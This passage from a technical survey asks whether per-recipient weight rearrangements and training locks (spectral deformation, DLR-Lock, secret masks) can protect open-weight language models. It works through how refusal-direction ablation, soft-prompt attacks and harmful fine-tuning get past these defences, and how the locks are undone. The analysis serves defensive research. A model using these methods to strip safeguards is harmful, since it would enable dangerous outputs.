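Giving each copy a different internal layout is the closest equivalent in a model to inserting idle instructions and shuffling blocks in diversified software. It requires none of the training that made separate copies so expensive in the classifier experiments. The variants behave identically even though nearly all of their weights may differ.

### Rearranging a small network

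Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two units' results. Here are three versions of the network, worked out for the input (1, 1).

| | Original | Reordered | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | max(0, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂) = 3 | max(0, 3*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2 | max(0, 10*x*₁ + 20*x*₂) = 30 |
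| Second unit | max(0, 3*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2 | max(0, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂) = 3 | max(0, 3*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2 |
| Output | 4·3 + 5·2 = 22 | 5·2 + 4·3 = 22 | 0.4·30 + 5·2 = 22 |

Reordering swaps the units together with their outgoing weights. A layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders. Rescaling multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a positive number, here 10, and divides its outgoing weight by the same number. This leaves the output unchanged because max(0, 10*z*) equals 10·max(0, *z*).

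A rotation mixes the units' values with one another. If the network didn't replace negative values with zero, it would simply multiply the input by a matrix *W*₁ and then by a matrix *W*₂, and the developer could insert any invertible matrix *Q* and its inverse between them:

*W*₂*W*₁*x* = (*W*₂*Q*)(*Q*⁻¹*W*₁)*x*.

If *Q* is orthogonal, it rotates the hidden values, possibly with a mirror reflection, and leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. Rotation can change what the zeroing step removes, because that step treats each number separately. For example, turning the pair (3, −4) halfway round gives (−3, 4), so zeroing removes the first number instead of the second. A developer can therefore rotate the hidden values only where no such step comes between the rotation and its inverse.

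For some kinds of network, these are the only possible changes. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, under known conditions, two networks that use the hyperbolic tangent and compute the same function differ only in the order of their units and the signs of some weights. Networks that set negative values to zero can have further, hidden differences.

### Rotating a transformer

Large language models are transformers, which keep a running list of activations for each piece of the text. The list starts as an entry in an embedding table. Each block of the network reads the list through one matrix, applies a nonlinear computation, and adds its result to the list through another matrix. An output matrix then turns the list into scores for the next piece of text. Refusal-direction ablation works on this list, so a developer who wants to obstruct the ablation would rotate the list.

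Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that any orthogonal matrix *Q* will do. In the notation used here, the developer changes four kinds of matrix:

| Part of the model | Original | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | *E* | *Q*⁻¹*E* |
| Matrices that read the list | *W*ᵣ | *W*ᵣ*Q* |
| Matrices that write to the list | *W*ₐ | *Q*⁻¹*W*ₐ |
| Output matrix | *W*ₒ | *W*ₒ*Q* |

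Where the original model holds the list *a*, the rotated copy holds *Q*⁻¹*a*. A block in the copy reads this list through *W*ᵣ*Q*. Since *W*ᵣ*QQ*⁻¹*a* = *W*ᵣ*a*, the nonlinear part of the block receives the same numbers as in the original model. The block then writes its result in rotated form to match the rest of the list, and the output matrix undoes the rotation at the end.

One of the proof's two conditions is that the same rotation runs through the whole model, from the embedding table to the output matrix, as *ARO* (2026) also notes. If two blocks used different rotations, they would add incompatible results to a shared list.

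The other condition concerns normalization, a step between blocks that keeps the activations at a steady size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the list by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. Models usually also multiply each entry by a learned scale factor, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the developer can merge these factors into the next matrix before rotating. An older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries, so it treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from the others. Ashkboos and colleagues moved this subtraction into the neighboring matrices, which leaves an equivalent model that uses RMSNorm.

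Developers have less freedom inside the blocks. Attention, the part of a block that lets one piece of text draw on others, compares "queries" with "keys" and then passes on "values". According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), a developer can rotate the values freely. But many models encode positions in the text by rotating pairs of query and key entries, so the developer can only rotate each pair separately. Query heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) that share their keys and values must also share a rotation. In the feed-forward part of a block, reordering is always possible. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that rescaling works there too, though in the gated layers of many current models it applies to only one of the two incoming branches.

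Engineers already rotate large models for reasons unrelated to security. Ashkboos and colleagues chose rotations that concentrate the important information in some entries, then deleted the others to make the model smaller. *QuaRot* (2024) describes rotating Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters so that they still work when their numbers are stored at very low precision.

### Copies made in seconds

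In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues at Meta and the French research institute Inria gave each recipient's copy of a model a different internal arrangement without changing its function. The developer can then identify whose copy leaked by examining it. With 16 possible arrangements at each of 64 places, a developer could make about 10^77 different copies.

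On Meta's first LLaMA models, reordering took 3.5 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model and 37 seconds for the largest, without a graphics processor. Rescaling was quicker, and changing the queries and keys took up to 106 seconds. A developer could easily make these changes for every recipient.

In practice, the copies didn't behave exactly like the original because computers round the weights. Their next piece of text differed from the original's in 1.77 percent of cases when the researchers combined all their changes, and in about 0.2 percent when they applied only one kind. The researchers considered this too little to affect the model's usefulness.

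They also fine-tuned one marked model for each kind of change and could still read the whole identifier afterward. Fine-tuning evidently changes weights far too little to hide how the developer arranged them. But a recipient who knows the method can rearrange them again, also within seconds and without harming the model. The developer can then tell that the copy is unauthorized but not who leaked it.

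### Why a borrowed activation change misses

Layout changes do stop one kind of attack artifact. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with a model of two networks. The first turns an input *x* into a list of *H* features, φ(*x*), and computes its output with a list of readout weights *w*:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The second network has features *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and readout weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q*ᵀ is *Q* with its rows and columns exchanged. Its output is

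(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · (*QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*),

so the networks agree on every input. They also agree on every altered input, and an attack that changes only the input therefore carries over perfectly. The classifier variants resisted borrowed pictures because their add-ons responded differently to altered pictures. Copies that differ only in layout have no such protection, and a prompt that gets around the safeguard of one will get around the safeguards of all, apart from rounding.

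Now suppose an attacker adds a fixed list of numbers δ to the features. The first network's output changes by *w* · δ, while the second network's changes by

(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · δ = *w* · (*Q*δ).

The effect is the same for every δ only if *Q*ᵀ*w* = *w*, meaning that the change of layout leaves the readout weights unchanged. For a given size of δ, the attacker does the most damage to the first network by pointing δ along *w*. The share of that damage that carries over to the second network is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*.

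For a random rotation, this share is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half the time the borrowed change pushes the second network the wrong way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

√(2 / (π*H*)).

On average, the share of the effect retained is about 8 percent for 100 features and 1.2 percent for 4,096, the length of the running list in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. With 4,096 features, the chance of retaining a tenth of the effect or more is below three in a billion, according to Gupta and colleagues' bound.

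To test whether real models behave similarly, they trained ten image classifiers of the same design with different random choices, then computed changes that would make pictures from one category pass for another. Changes to the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers the attack had not used. Changes to the activations worked on the attacked classifiers but mostly failed on others, even when the changes were made larger or computed on several classifiers at once. Changes to the first layer's activations occasionally worked on other classifiers, possibly because the classifiers had not yet diverged much there.

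For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that an attacker optimizes and feeds into the model in place of words. They attacked eight models, grouped so that those in each group had activation lists of equal length, and repeated each attack five times. Soft prompts that made one model give harmful answers almost never worked on another. Attacks written as ordinary text worked on other models much more often. In a test on 16 models that accept both images and text, text computed using two of the models succeeded every time on some of the other 14 and never on others.

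Soft prompts did carry over between related models. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved it at several stages, which gave them 13 models including the original. Soft prompts made on one of these models consistently worked on others, often just as well. The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two of the 13 was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

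Given this result, if a developer produces variants by fine-tuning alone, an activation change that works on one could also work on the others. A rotation should prevent that. Gupta and colleagues suggest that scrambling the weights might be a defense, but their experiments compared separately trained and fine-tuned models rather than deliberately rearranged copies. They also point out that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that the success of their soft prompts depended heavily on chance, even on the attacked model.

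### Recomputing the direction

An attacker with a recipe has no need to borrow. Refusal-direction ablation starts from the difference between two average activations, μ, which *Selective Steering* (2026) gives as the most established way to find such a direction:

*r* = μ(dangerous) − μ(harmless).

In a rotated copy, every list of activations *a* becomes *Q*⁻¹*a*. The averages rotate along with the lists, and so does their difference:

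*Q*⁻¹μ(dangerous) − *Q*⁻¹μ(harmless) = *Q*⁻¹*r*.

The recipe next scales the direction to length 1, giving *u*, and removes it from every list. On the original copy it replaces *a* with *a* − (*u* · *a*)*u*. On the rotated copy it does the same with *Q*⁻¹*a* and *Q*⁻¹*u*. Because a rotation leaves dot products unchanged, the result is

*Q*⁻¹*a* − (*u* · *a*)*Q*⁻¹*u* = *Q*⁻¹[*a* − (*u* · *a*)*u*].

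This is the original copy's edited list, rotated. The next matrix in the rotated copy contains the factor *Q*, which undoes the rotation, so from there on the two edited copies compute the same thing and, except for rounding, give the same answer to every request. If ablation makes the original answer 90 percent of dangerous requests, it makes the rotated copy answer the same 90 percent.

The attacker does not need to know *Q*, so choosing it with a long secret key makes no difference. Many versions of the recipe compute several candidate directions and keep the best. The choice will be the same on both copies if it depends only on the edited model's answers or on lengths and angles.

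In the invented example below, each copy has two activations. Copy B rotates each pair (*a*₁, *a*₂) of copy A into (0.6*a*₁ − 0.8*a*₂, 0.8*a*₁ + 0.6*a*₂). Each copy computes a refusal score from its pair and refuses when the score is above 3.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for dangerous requests | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |
| Average for harmless requests | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Difference | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
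| Readout weights for the refusal score | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Score for dangerous requests | 5 | 5 |
| Score for harmless requests | 0 | 0 |

On copy A, the refusal direction is (1, 0), so removing it sets the first number to zero. The next table shows what happens on copy B if the attacker reuses copy A's direction or recomputes the direction on copy B.

| Copy B | Direction borrowed from A | Direction recomputed on B |
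|---|---|---|
| Direction removed | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Dangerous requests after the edit | (0, 7) | (−4, 3) |
| Harmless requests after the edit | (0, 3) | (−4, 3) |
| Score for dangerous requests | 5.6 | 0 |
| Score for harmless requests | 2.4 | 0 |

The edit with the borrowed direction damages copy B, which still refuses dangerous requests. The second number in copy A was 5 for both kinds of request, and copy B can recover that value with the weights (−0.8, 0.6). After the borrowed edit, those weights give 4.2 for one kind of request and 1.8 for the other. The recomputed edit reduces the refusal score to zero for both kinds and keeps the recovered value at 5.

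A borrowed direction works even less well in a real model, which has many more activations. With two activations, the borrowed direction still overlaps considerably with the copy's own refusal direction. With 4,096, removing the borrowed direction would on average leave 99.98 percent of the difference along the copy's own refusal direction. Removing the recomputed direction eliminates all of that difference, whatever the number of activations.

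If a model's design permits a layout change that isn't a rotation, the match is no longer exact, because the change alters dot products. The recipe can still find the direction because it measures the difference between the averages on the copy itself. Removing that difference makes the averages equal, and only the side effects on individual requests can vary.

### Training a rotated copy

Harmful fine-tuning also adapts to the layout. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof for plain gradient descent. Let θ be the weights, *L* the loss, ∇*L* its gradient and η the step size. If *R* rotates the weights and the loss along with them, the gradient on the rotated side is *R*∇*L*(θ), and one step of training gives

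*R*θ − η*R*∇*L*(θ) = *R*[θ − η∇*L*(θ)].

Rotating the weights and then training therefore gives the same result as training and then rotating. This holds at every step, so if both copies are trained on the same examples in the same order, they remain rotated versions of each other and behave identically. Rotating a transformer's activations counts as such a rotation of its weights, provided the developer has merged the normalization factors in both copies.

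Xu, Xiang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for reordering directly for transformers in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023). The gradient in a reordered model is the original gradient in the new order, and training the two models from matching weights produces the same model except for the order.

An important exception is Adam, the optimizer most people use to train language models, which gives each weight its own step size based on the size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose two weights have the gradient (5, 0) on one copy, and a rotation turns this into (3, 4) on another. Plain gradient descent would move each copy along its own gradient, so the two steps would still match after accounting for the rotation. Adam's first step makes all the nonzero entries the same size, so it moves the first copy along (1, 0) and the second along (1,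 1). The second copy's step is about eight degrees off the matching direction. It still lowers the loss, but from then on the copies differ by more than the rotation. Reordering the weights doesn't cause this difference, because Adam applies the same rule to every weight regardless of its position.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured this by training twin small transformers on a form of arithmetic. The twins initially computed the same function but had different rotations inside their attention heads. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end the matrices that combine their queries and keys differed by 56 percent. Under plain gradient descent, the twins diverged only by rounding error.

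But rotation didn't make the twins learn less well. Singh repeated the test with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to some of the matrices. The rotated twins again separated at once under Adam, but their errors on new data remained close, differing by 0.0008 nats (a unit of prediction error) on a text task. None of these tests involved a safeguard, so they only suggest what would happen in harmful fine-tuning.

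Rotation can slow Adam, however. Maes and colleagues trained models from scratch in randomly rotated coordinates and found a slowdown of 16 percent for GPT-2, an early language model, and 96 percent for an image model. These figures come from mixing weights across the whole network, which a function-preserving change can't do. Rotating the activations mixes only weights that enter the same unit or leave the same unit. Mixing the weights that enter a unit did not slow training, and mixing those that leave a unit slowed it less than mixing the whole network did. The 16 percent figure therefore probably overstates how much a layout change would slow an attacker on a model like GPT-2.

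Even a much larger slowdown would matter little. In the earlier illustration with 100 variants, doubling the length of every run would raise the attackers' total only from 1,200 to 1,400 hours. An attacker could also avoid the slowdown. Singh shows that Muon, a newer optimizer, follows rotations as plain gradient descent does. Maes and colleagues found that Adam trained GPT-2 faster than usual when they used the gradients to choose the rotation, with fairly small overhead.

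Rescaling affects even plain gradient descent. If a developer multiplies a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the gradient for the incoming weights becomes 10 times smaller while the weights are 10 times larger. Relative to their size, training then changes the incoming weights 100 times more slowly and the outgoing weights 100 times faster. A developer could use such imbalances to slow training, but a recipient can reverse the rescaling.

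### Layouts with a secret key

In *Secret Coordinates*, Choi (2026) looks for attacks that a hidden layout would obstruct. The paper is an MIT student project report and contains proofs and simulations for toy networks, but no tests on a language model.

In Choi's scheme, a developer uses a secret key to pick a function-preserving change and publishes the changed weights. Anyone can run the model. People with the key can undo the change, edit the model in its original layout and reapply the change, while everyone else has to edit the published layout. Choi wanted to make unauthorized editing harder than authorized editing. A developer who used a different key for each recipient, and kept the keys, would get per-recipient variants.

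Choi defines security through an "edit-forgery game". A challenger picks a model and a key, publishes the rearranged model, and sets an editing task. The adversary doesn't have the key, may use only a specified family of edits, and has a limited budget, which can cover the size of the edit, the amount of data or the number of training steps. The adversary wins if the edited model scores above a threshold on the task. The measure of protection is

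cheapest successful edit without the key / cheapest successful edit with the key.

This ratio depends on which edits the adversary may use, so a layout that is secure against one family of edits can be useless against another.

The main theorem concerns edits that strengthen or weaken individual hidden features. In a two-layer network without a zeroing step, such an edit is a diagonal matrix, meaning that all its entries off the main diagonal are zero. Suppose the network has two features and the intended edit strengthens the first by 1 and weakens the second by 1. With the rotation from the earlier example, the edit changes as follows:

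| | Original layout | | Published layout | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | 0 | −0.28 | 0.96 |
| Second row | 0 | −1 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

An adversary who can adjust only single features of the published model can match the two diagonal entries, −0.28 and 0.28, but not the two entries of 0.96. The matched entries make up 7.8 percent of the intended edit, measured by the sum of the squared entries.

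Choi proved that for *d* features and a random rotation, the average share captured is

2 / (*d* + 2).

Each diagonal entry in the published layout is a random weighted average of the original diagonal entries. The theorem assumes that the original entries add up to zero, so they largely cancel out in the average when *d* is large. The average share left on the diagonal is 50 percent for two features and 0.05 percent for 4,096. The assumption is necessary because a rotation can't hide scaling all features by the same factor, which looks the same in every layout.

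Choi extends the idea to edits confined to one group of features, such as an attention head. With *h* equal groups and thorough mixing, an adversary working on the published groups captures roughly 1/*h* of the edit. This mixing may not be possible in real transformers, because different heads attend to different parts of the text and mixing them generally changes the output.

The protection ends once the adversary can use a dense update, which changes all the entries of a matrix together. LoRA updates are dense but have a low rank. An update of rank *k* is the product *UV*ᵀ of two narrow matrices with *k* columns each, so it takes few numbers to describe. If a change of layout multiplies a weight matrix by *A* on one side and *B*⁻¹ on the other, the update the attacker needs becomes

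*AUV*ᵀ*B*⁻¹ = (*AU*)(*B*⁻ᵀ*V*)ᵀ,

where *B*⁻ᵀ is the transpose of *B*⁻¹. This still has *k* columns on each side. The hidden layout doesn't make a successful low-rank update any larger, and in Choi's simulations the dense attacks succeeded as soon as their rank reached that of the intended edit.

Choi says the scheme doesn't block dense LoRA, full fine-tuning or activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. These attacks include the usual forms of harmful fine-tuning and refusal-direction ablation. Another such attack recovers the original layout by comparing the published weights with a related public model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports an attack of this kind on hidden reorderings.

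Where having the key does make an edit simpler, the difference is small in absolute terms. To adjust one feature out of 4,096, a person with the key changes one number, while an adversary without it needs a dense rank-1 update, which is specified by 8,192 numbers. That is very small for a model with billions of weights, and training finds the update automatically.

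## Can each copy be locked against further training?

Rearranging a copy's weights barely changes *r*, the work of running a recipe on one more copy. Locking is meant to raise *r* directly. The developer changes the model so that people can still run it but training it takes much more work, which would obstruct harmful fine-tuning. Attackers facing different copies would then have to do that extra work for each one.

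A developer could also lock a single shared model, so locking is a reason to make per-recipient variants only if giving each copy its own secret makes the lock stronger.

### Making the loss too steep

How large a training step can safely be depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss depends on two weights, *u* and *v*:

*L* = ½(10,000*u*² + *v*²).

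The best value of both weights is zero. The gradient for *u* is 10,000*u*, so a step of size η changes *u* to (1 − 10,000η)*u*. If η is above 0.0002, *u* overshoots zero and lands farther away than before, and training diverges. A safe step size is one divided by the largest curvature, here 0.0001, but *v* then covers only 0.01 percent of its remaining distance per step and needs about 6,900 steps to get halfway. If both curvatures were 1, a single step of size 1 would take both weights to zero.

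Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, create this steepness on purpose. They work with a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along particular directions. Any weight matrix can take the form *W* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain the directions and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. Their method, spectral deformation, multiplies some of the largest singular values by a factor α, which gives a new diagonal matrix Σ̃. It then adds a layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor:

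*W* = (*U*ΣΣ̃⁻¹*U*ᵀ)(*U*Σ̃*V*ᵀ).

The product equals the original matrix, so the output stays the same. For example, if a layer multiplies a single number by 3 and α = 10,000, the developer replaces it with one layer that multiplies by 30,000 and another that divides by 10,000. An input of 1 still gives 3. But if a training step adds 0.001 to the second layer's weight, the output jumps to 33. The same change to the original layer's weight would have raised the output only to 3.001.

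An attacker therefore has to take very small steps, and many language models stop learning once the steps get small enough. With a large enough α, no step size works. Adam, which gives each weight its own step size, would solve the example with *u* and *v*, but in a deformed network the steepest directions combine weights from different layers.

Deforming ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds. Scores on general tests moved by no more than one percentage point, even with α at one billion.

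### What happened when attackers varied the step size

Rosati and colleagues tested the method mainly against relearning attacks, which use further training to restore dangerous knowledge that developers had trained a model to lose. They used a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and counted an attack as successful when the model scored above 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology.

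Researchers first tested ten earlier defenses against further training. With the smallest training steps, several lasted the full 510-step run. With larger steps, all ten failed, most in fewer than 70 steps. TAR, a defense that trains a model against simulated tampering, kept the score at 31 percent after 510 small steps but let it reach 62 percent after about 66 large ones. An attacker who tried a few step sizes would have beaten all ten defenses.

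Spectral deformation with α = 10,000 made training diverge at every step size tested, usually within ten steps. The damaged models scored 17 to 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. The researchers count this as a success for the defense because the attacker gets a broken model. Three curvature-aware optimizers also failed once α was high enough.

The factor has to be large, though. In harmful fine-tuning of the same model, some runs still succeeded at α = 10,000, and it took α = 1,000,000 for all of them to diverge. A factor that is too small can even help the attacker, because it makes the gradients larger without making training unstable. On the 20-billion-parameter model, α = 1,000 cut the steps needed to reach the target from 580 to about 16 in one setting, although at least one run diverged. Rosati and colleagues then used this effect against the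 earlier defenses. After a mild deformation with α = 10, one defense lasted about 23 steps instead of 510.

The lock also stops harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights. In an earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues compared training locks to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music, and to the laws against circumventing it. Such laws can deter a company from breaking a lock that is technically easy to break, but they probably won't deter someone who already intends to misuse the model.

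### Undoing the lock without a key

The simplest way around spectral deformation is to multiply each enlarged matrix by the layer that compensates for it, which gives back the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues concede this, but they did not try to disguise the added layers, because they had proved that a more general attack would work even if the layers were disguised.

Suppose a network has *n* layers and its largest singular value is *M*. According to their theorem, an attacker who adds at most

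(*k* − 1)·*n*

linear layers can reduce the largest singular value to *M*^(1/*k*) without changing the output. The attacker replaces one matrix that stretches a direction by *M* with *k* matrices in a row that each stretch it by the *k*th root. With *M* = 10,000 and *k* = 4, each matrix stretches by 10, since 10·10·10·10 = 10,000. This takes up to three extra layers for every original one, so a network with 32 layers would need at most 96 more.

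The developer could respond by raising *M* to 1,000,000. The attacker then needs *k* = 6 to get back to 10, which means two more layers for each original one. A hundredfold increase in the lock's strength makes the attacker's model only about one and a half times larger.

The researchers tried this on one deformed layer of the Llama model. The right-hand column below shows the root of α remaining in each layer after the attack.

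| α on the locked layer | Layers added before relearning worked | Factor left in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 | 178 |

With one fewer layer, a factor of at least 1,000 remained, and training still diverged. Unlocking a whole model takes more resources, because moderate factors in many layers multiply together. On a 360-million-parameter model with every layer deformed at α = 10 million, the attacker needed about ten times as many parameters. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

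The developer could give every recipient a differently deformed copy. The method can already pick layers at random, so the developer could use a secret key to draw new layers and factors each time. Copy A might have enlarged singular values in layers 3 and 17, and copy B in layers 8 and 20. But an attacker can compute everything useful in the key from the weights. A standard matrix calculation returns every layer's singular values and their directions, and the same program can then add as many layers as that copy requires.

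In the earlier illustration with 100 variants, the slowdown from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds would raise the attackers' total from 1,200 hours to about 1,560. The attackers could avoid even this increase by multiplying the neighboring layers back together.

Improving this kind of lock would probably not help. Rosati and colleagues also proved that, under common assumptions about a network's inputs and activation functions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. A lock that relies on high curvature therefore needs large singular values in those matrices, where the attacker can measure and reduce them. The researchers conclude that future defenses should do something other than slow convergence.

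### Making every training step expensive

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) presents DLR-Lock, a method that mainly increases the resources needed for each training step rather than the number of steps.

They define a lock's strength by a factor κ. For every task and every level of performance *p*,

cost of reaching *p* from the locked model ≥ κ · cost of reaching *p* from the original.

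The compute needed for an attack is the fewest GPU-hours in which an attacker could actually carry it out, including failed trials. In the earlier arithmetic, *r* becomes κ·*r*. The locked model must also perform nearly as well as the original.

Sakamoto and colleagues assume that the attacker has the published weights and knows exactly how the lock works. Their definition allows the developer to keep some information private, but they want the protection to come from the model's structure. They exclude attackers no lock can stop, namely those with the resources to train a comparable model from scratch or to distill one (train a new model to imitate the locked one's outputs).

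For the same reason, they reject locks based on function-preserving changes. For example, inserting a secret invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers can make both layers very hard to train. But an attacker can multiply the layers together, which cancels the secret matrix, and then split the product into two factors by a standard rule. The new factors depend only on the product, so recipients with different secret matrices would all arrive at the same pair.

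The researchers also tried using training to find weights that resist further training. They tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 29 settings for the balance between preserving the network's function and making its weights hard to train. None of the runs found a solution that did both well, even though simple rescaling shows that such solutions exist. A developer who takes this approach has to use gradient descent to solve the same kind of problem that is supposed to be too hard for gradient descent.

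DLR-Lock relies on the fact that training a model takes more memory or computation than running it. A running model can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Training has to keep them or compute them again, because the gradient calculation works backward through the layers. A model with many thin layers can therefore need fairly little memory and computation to run, but much more of one or the other to train.

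The developer replaces the feed-forward part of every block with a long chain of small layers. Each layer changes its input *h* to

*h* + *aU*σ(*V*·norm(*h*)).

Here *V* reduces the list of *d* activations to *b* numbers, σ is a nonlinear function, *U* expands the result back to *d* numbers, and *a* is a learned scale. A layer has about 2*db* weights. In the smallest model the researchers tested, *d* is 1,024 and *b* is 32, so a layer has about 66,000 weights, and 141 such layers have as many weights as the part they replace. During training, every layer must store lists of length *d*, and the memory for these activations grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*b*, which is 32 here.

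The developer first trains each chain to imitate the part it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions.

### How much DLR-Lock costs each side

Locking reduces a model's quality. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the open-weight Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters fell from 40.3 to 36.8 percent, and the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 73.0 to 58.1 percent. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the larger loss to a fixed training budget and to not having Qwen3's original training data. Models that they trained themselves and locked using the same data lost less on most tests. But those models scored close to chance on MMLU before locking, so we can't tell from them whether a capable model would keep its knowledge.

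The locked model also runs more slowly than the original. With software written for it, the 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 times as long to read a prompt of 32,768 tokens (pieces of text), but 3.5 times as long to read a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

The researchers measured resistance by fine-tuning locked and original models on encyclopedia text. The locked 0.6-billion-parameter model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best result as the original needed to match it. The locked model also had to recompute activations, which adds a third to the arithmetic, so an attacker needs at least 6.4 times as much computation. In practice, the training took 109 times as long. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the factors were 13.3 for computation and 189 for time. Neither locked model reached the best result of its original.

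The factor of 109 overstates the cost to a competent attacker. It comes from unoptimized software, in which one training step took 24 times as long on the locked model. After ordinary software optimization of both models, a step took 5.3 times as long. Since the locked model also needs 4.8 times as many tokens, this suggests a total factor of about 25. If tampering with an unlocked copy costs $50, a locked one would cost around $1,250. That would deter some hobbyists but few organizations.

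The locks worked less well when the task required only a small change to the model. When the researchers trained models to label film reviews as positive or negative, locked and original models needed nearly the same number of steps, and only the time per step differed. Removing refusals may also require only a small change, since Qi and colleagues removed most of them from a Llama-2 model in five updates. When Sakamoto and colleagues trained on harmful answers, their locked models needed 1.9 to 3.2 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. However, they measured how well the models predicted harmful text and did not check whether the models would answer dangerous requests. Refusal-direction ablation needs no training, so the lock does little to obstruct it.

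### Attackers who know about the lock

The researchers then tested attacks designed for the lock. Recomputing activations instead of storing them removes the memory problem, but makes training take longer. Training the locked 0.6-billion-parameter model had exceeded the 80 gigabytes of memory on a high-end graphics processor. Recomputation reduced this to 31.8 gigabytes, less than the original model's 37.6.

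Freezing the new chains and training only the rest of the model doesn't avoid the added training burden, because gradients still have to pass through every chain. In a test that used LoRA on the attention layers, the best loss was 2.64, compared with 2.50 for training the whole locked model and 2.34 for training the original.

The most serious attack is to reverse the lock by training ordinary feed-forward parts to imitate the chains. The smallest run that came close to the best quality in the experiments took 7.5 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, slightly more than the developer had used to lock the model and about 50 times as many as one ordinary fine-tuning run. The attack was less efficient without the data that the developer had used for locking. The recovered model was still improving when the runs ended, so matching the original would take more computation.

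Sakamoto and colleagues point out that attackers need to recover the model only once, because one of them can distribute it and everyone else can then fine-tune it with the usual effort. Giving recipients different copies doesn't prevent this, just as it doesn't prevent people from sharing any other tampered model.

The table applies these results to the earlier example (*D* = 1,000 hours, *r* = 2 hours, *N* = 100). It assumes that κ is 25 and that attackers can reuse a finished change on identical copies but not on different ones.

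| Situation | Total work | Illustrative hours |
|---|---|---|
| Different copies, no lock | *D* + *N*·*r* | 1,200 |
| Identical copies, locked | *D* + κ·*r* | 1,050 |
| Different copies, locked | *D* + *N*·κ·*r* | 6,000 |
| One attacker unlocks a copy, fine-tunes it and shares it | *D* + 50*r* + *r* | 1,102 |

A lock and diversity complement each other when attackers can't share models. The lock determines how many hours a run takes, and diversity means attackers must repeat the run for every copy. Together they raise the total to 6,000 hours, which is only 6 percent of the 100,000 hours that full diversity would require.

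But the secret in each copy does not increase κ. The extra computing comes from the long chains, which anyone can see in the published model and which would be just as long in every copy. A developer who locked each copy separately would also use more than 40 fine-tuning runs' worth of computing per recipient, about as much as an attacker needs to undo one lock. Locking the model once and then giving each recipient a different layout would take much less computing.

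DLR-Lock partly escapes the limit theorem, which concerns locks that slow training by making the loss steep. An attacker undoes those locks by adding layers, but adding layers to DLR-Lock's chains would only lengthen the gradient calculation further.

The lock also makes the model learn less from each token, and this effect is harder to classify. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between the new chains and the parts they replace, and found it about as strong with a single wide layer as with 142 thin ones. If steepness contributes to the effect, an attacker might be able to reduce it by adjusting the singular values, but the researchers didn't test this attack. So the theorem doesn't cover the compute needed for each step, but it may cover the need for more steps. Even apart from the theorem, the lock can't force attackers to use much more compute than it took to apply,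 because they can reverse it.

### Secrets that the attacker really needs

With both of these locks, the attacker can compute everything necessary from the weights. A secret that the weights didn't reveal would give more protection. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) tries to build such a secret into a model during its original training. The developer chooses a private mask, which marks a subset of the weights, and trains the model around it. People who have the mask can later fine-tune only the marked weights. People without it train all the weights together, and their models performed substantially worse than ordinary models after the same fine-tuning.

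The experiments used GPT-2 and TinyLlama, which are small by current standards. Sakamoto and colleagues doubt that the method preserves quality, since models with and without a mask both scored near chance on some tests. They also suspect that an attacker could detect the mask from statistics such as the size of the weights.

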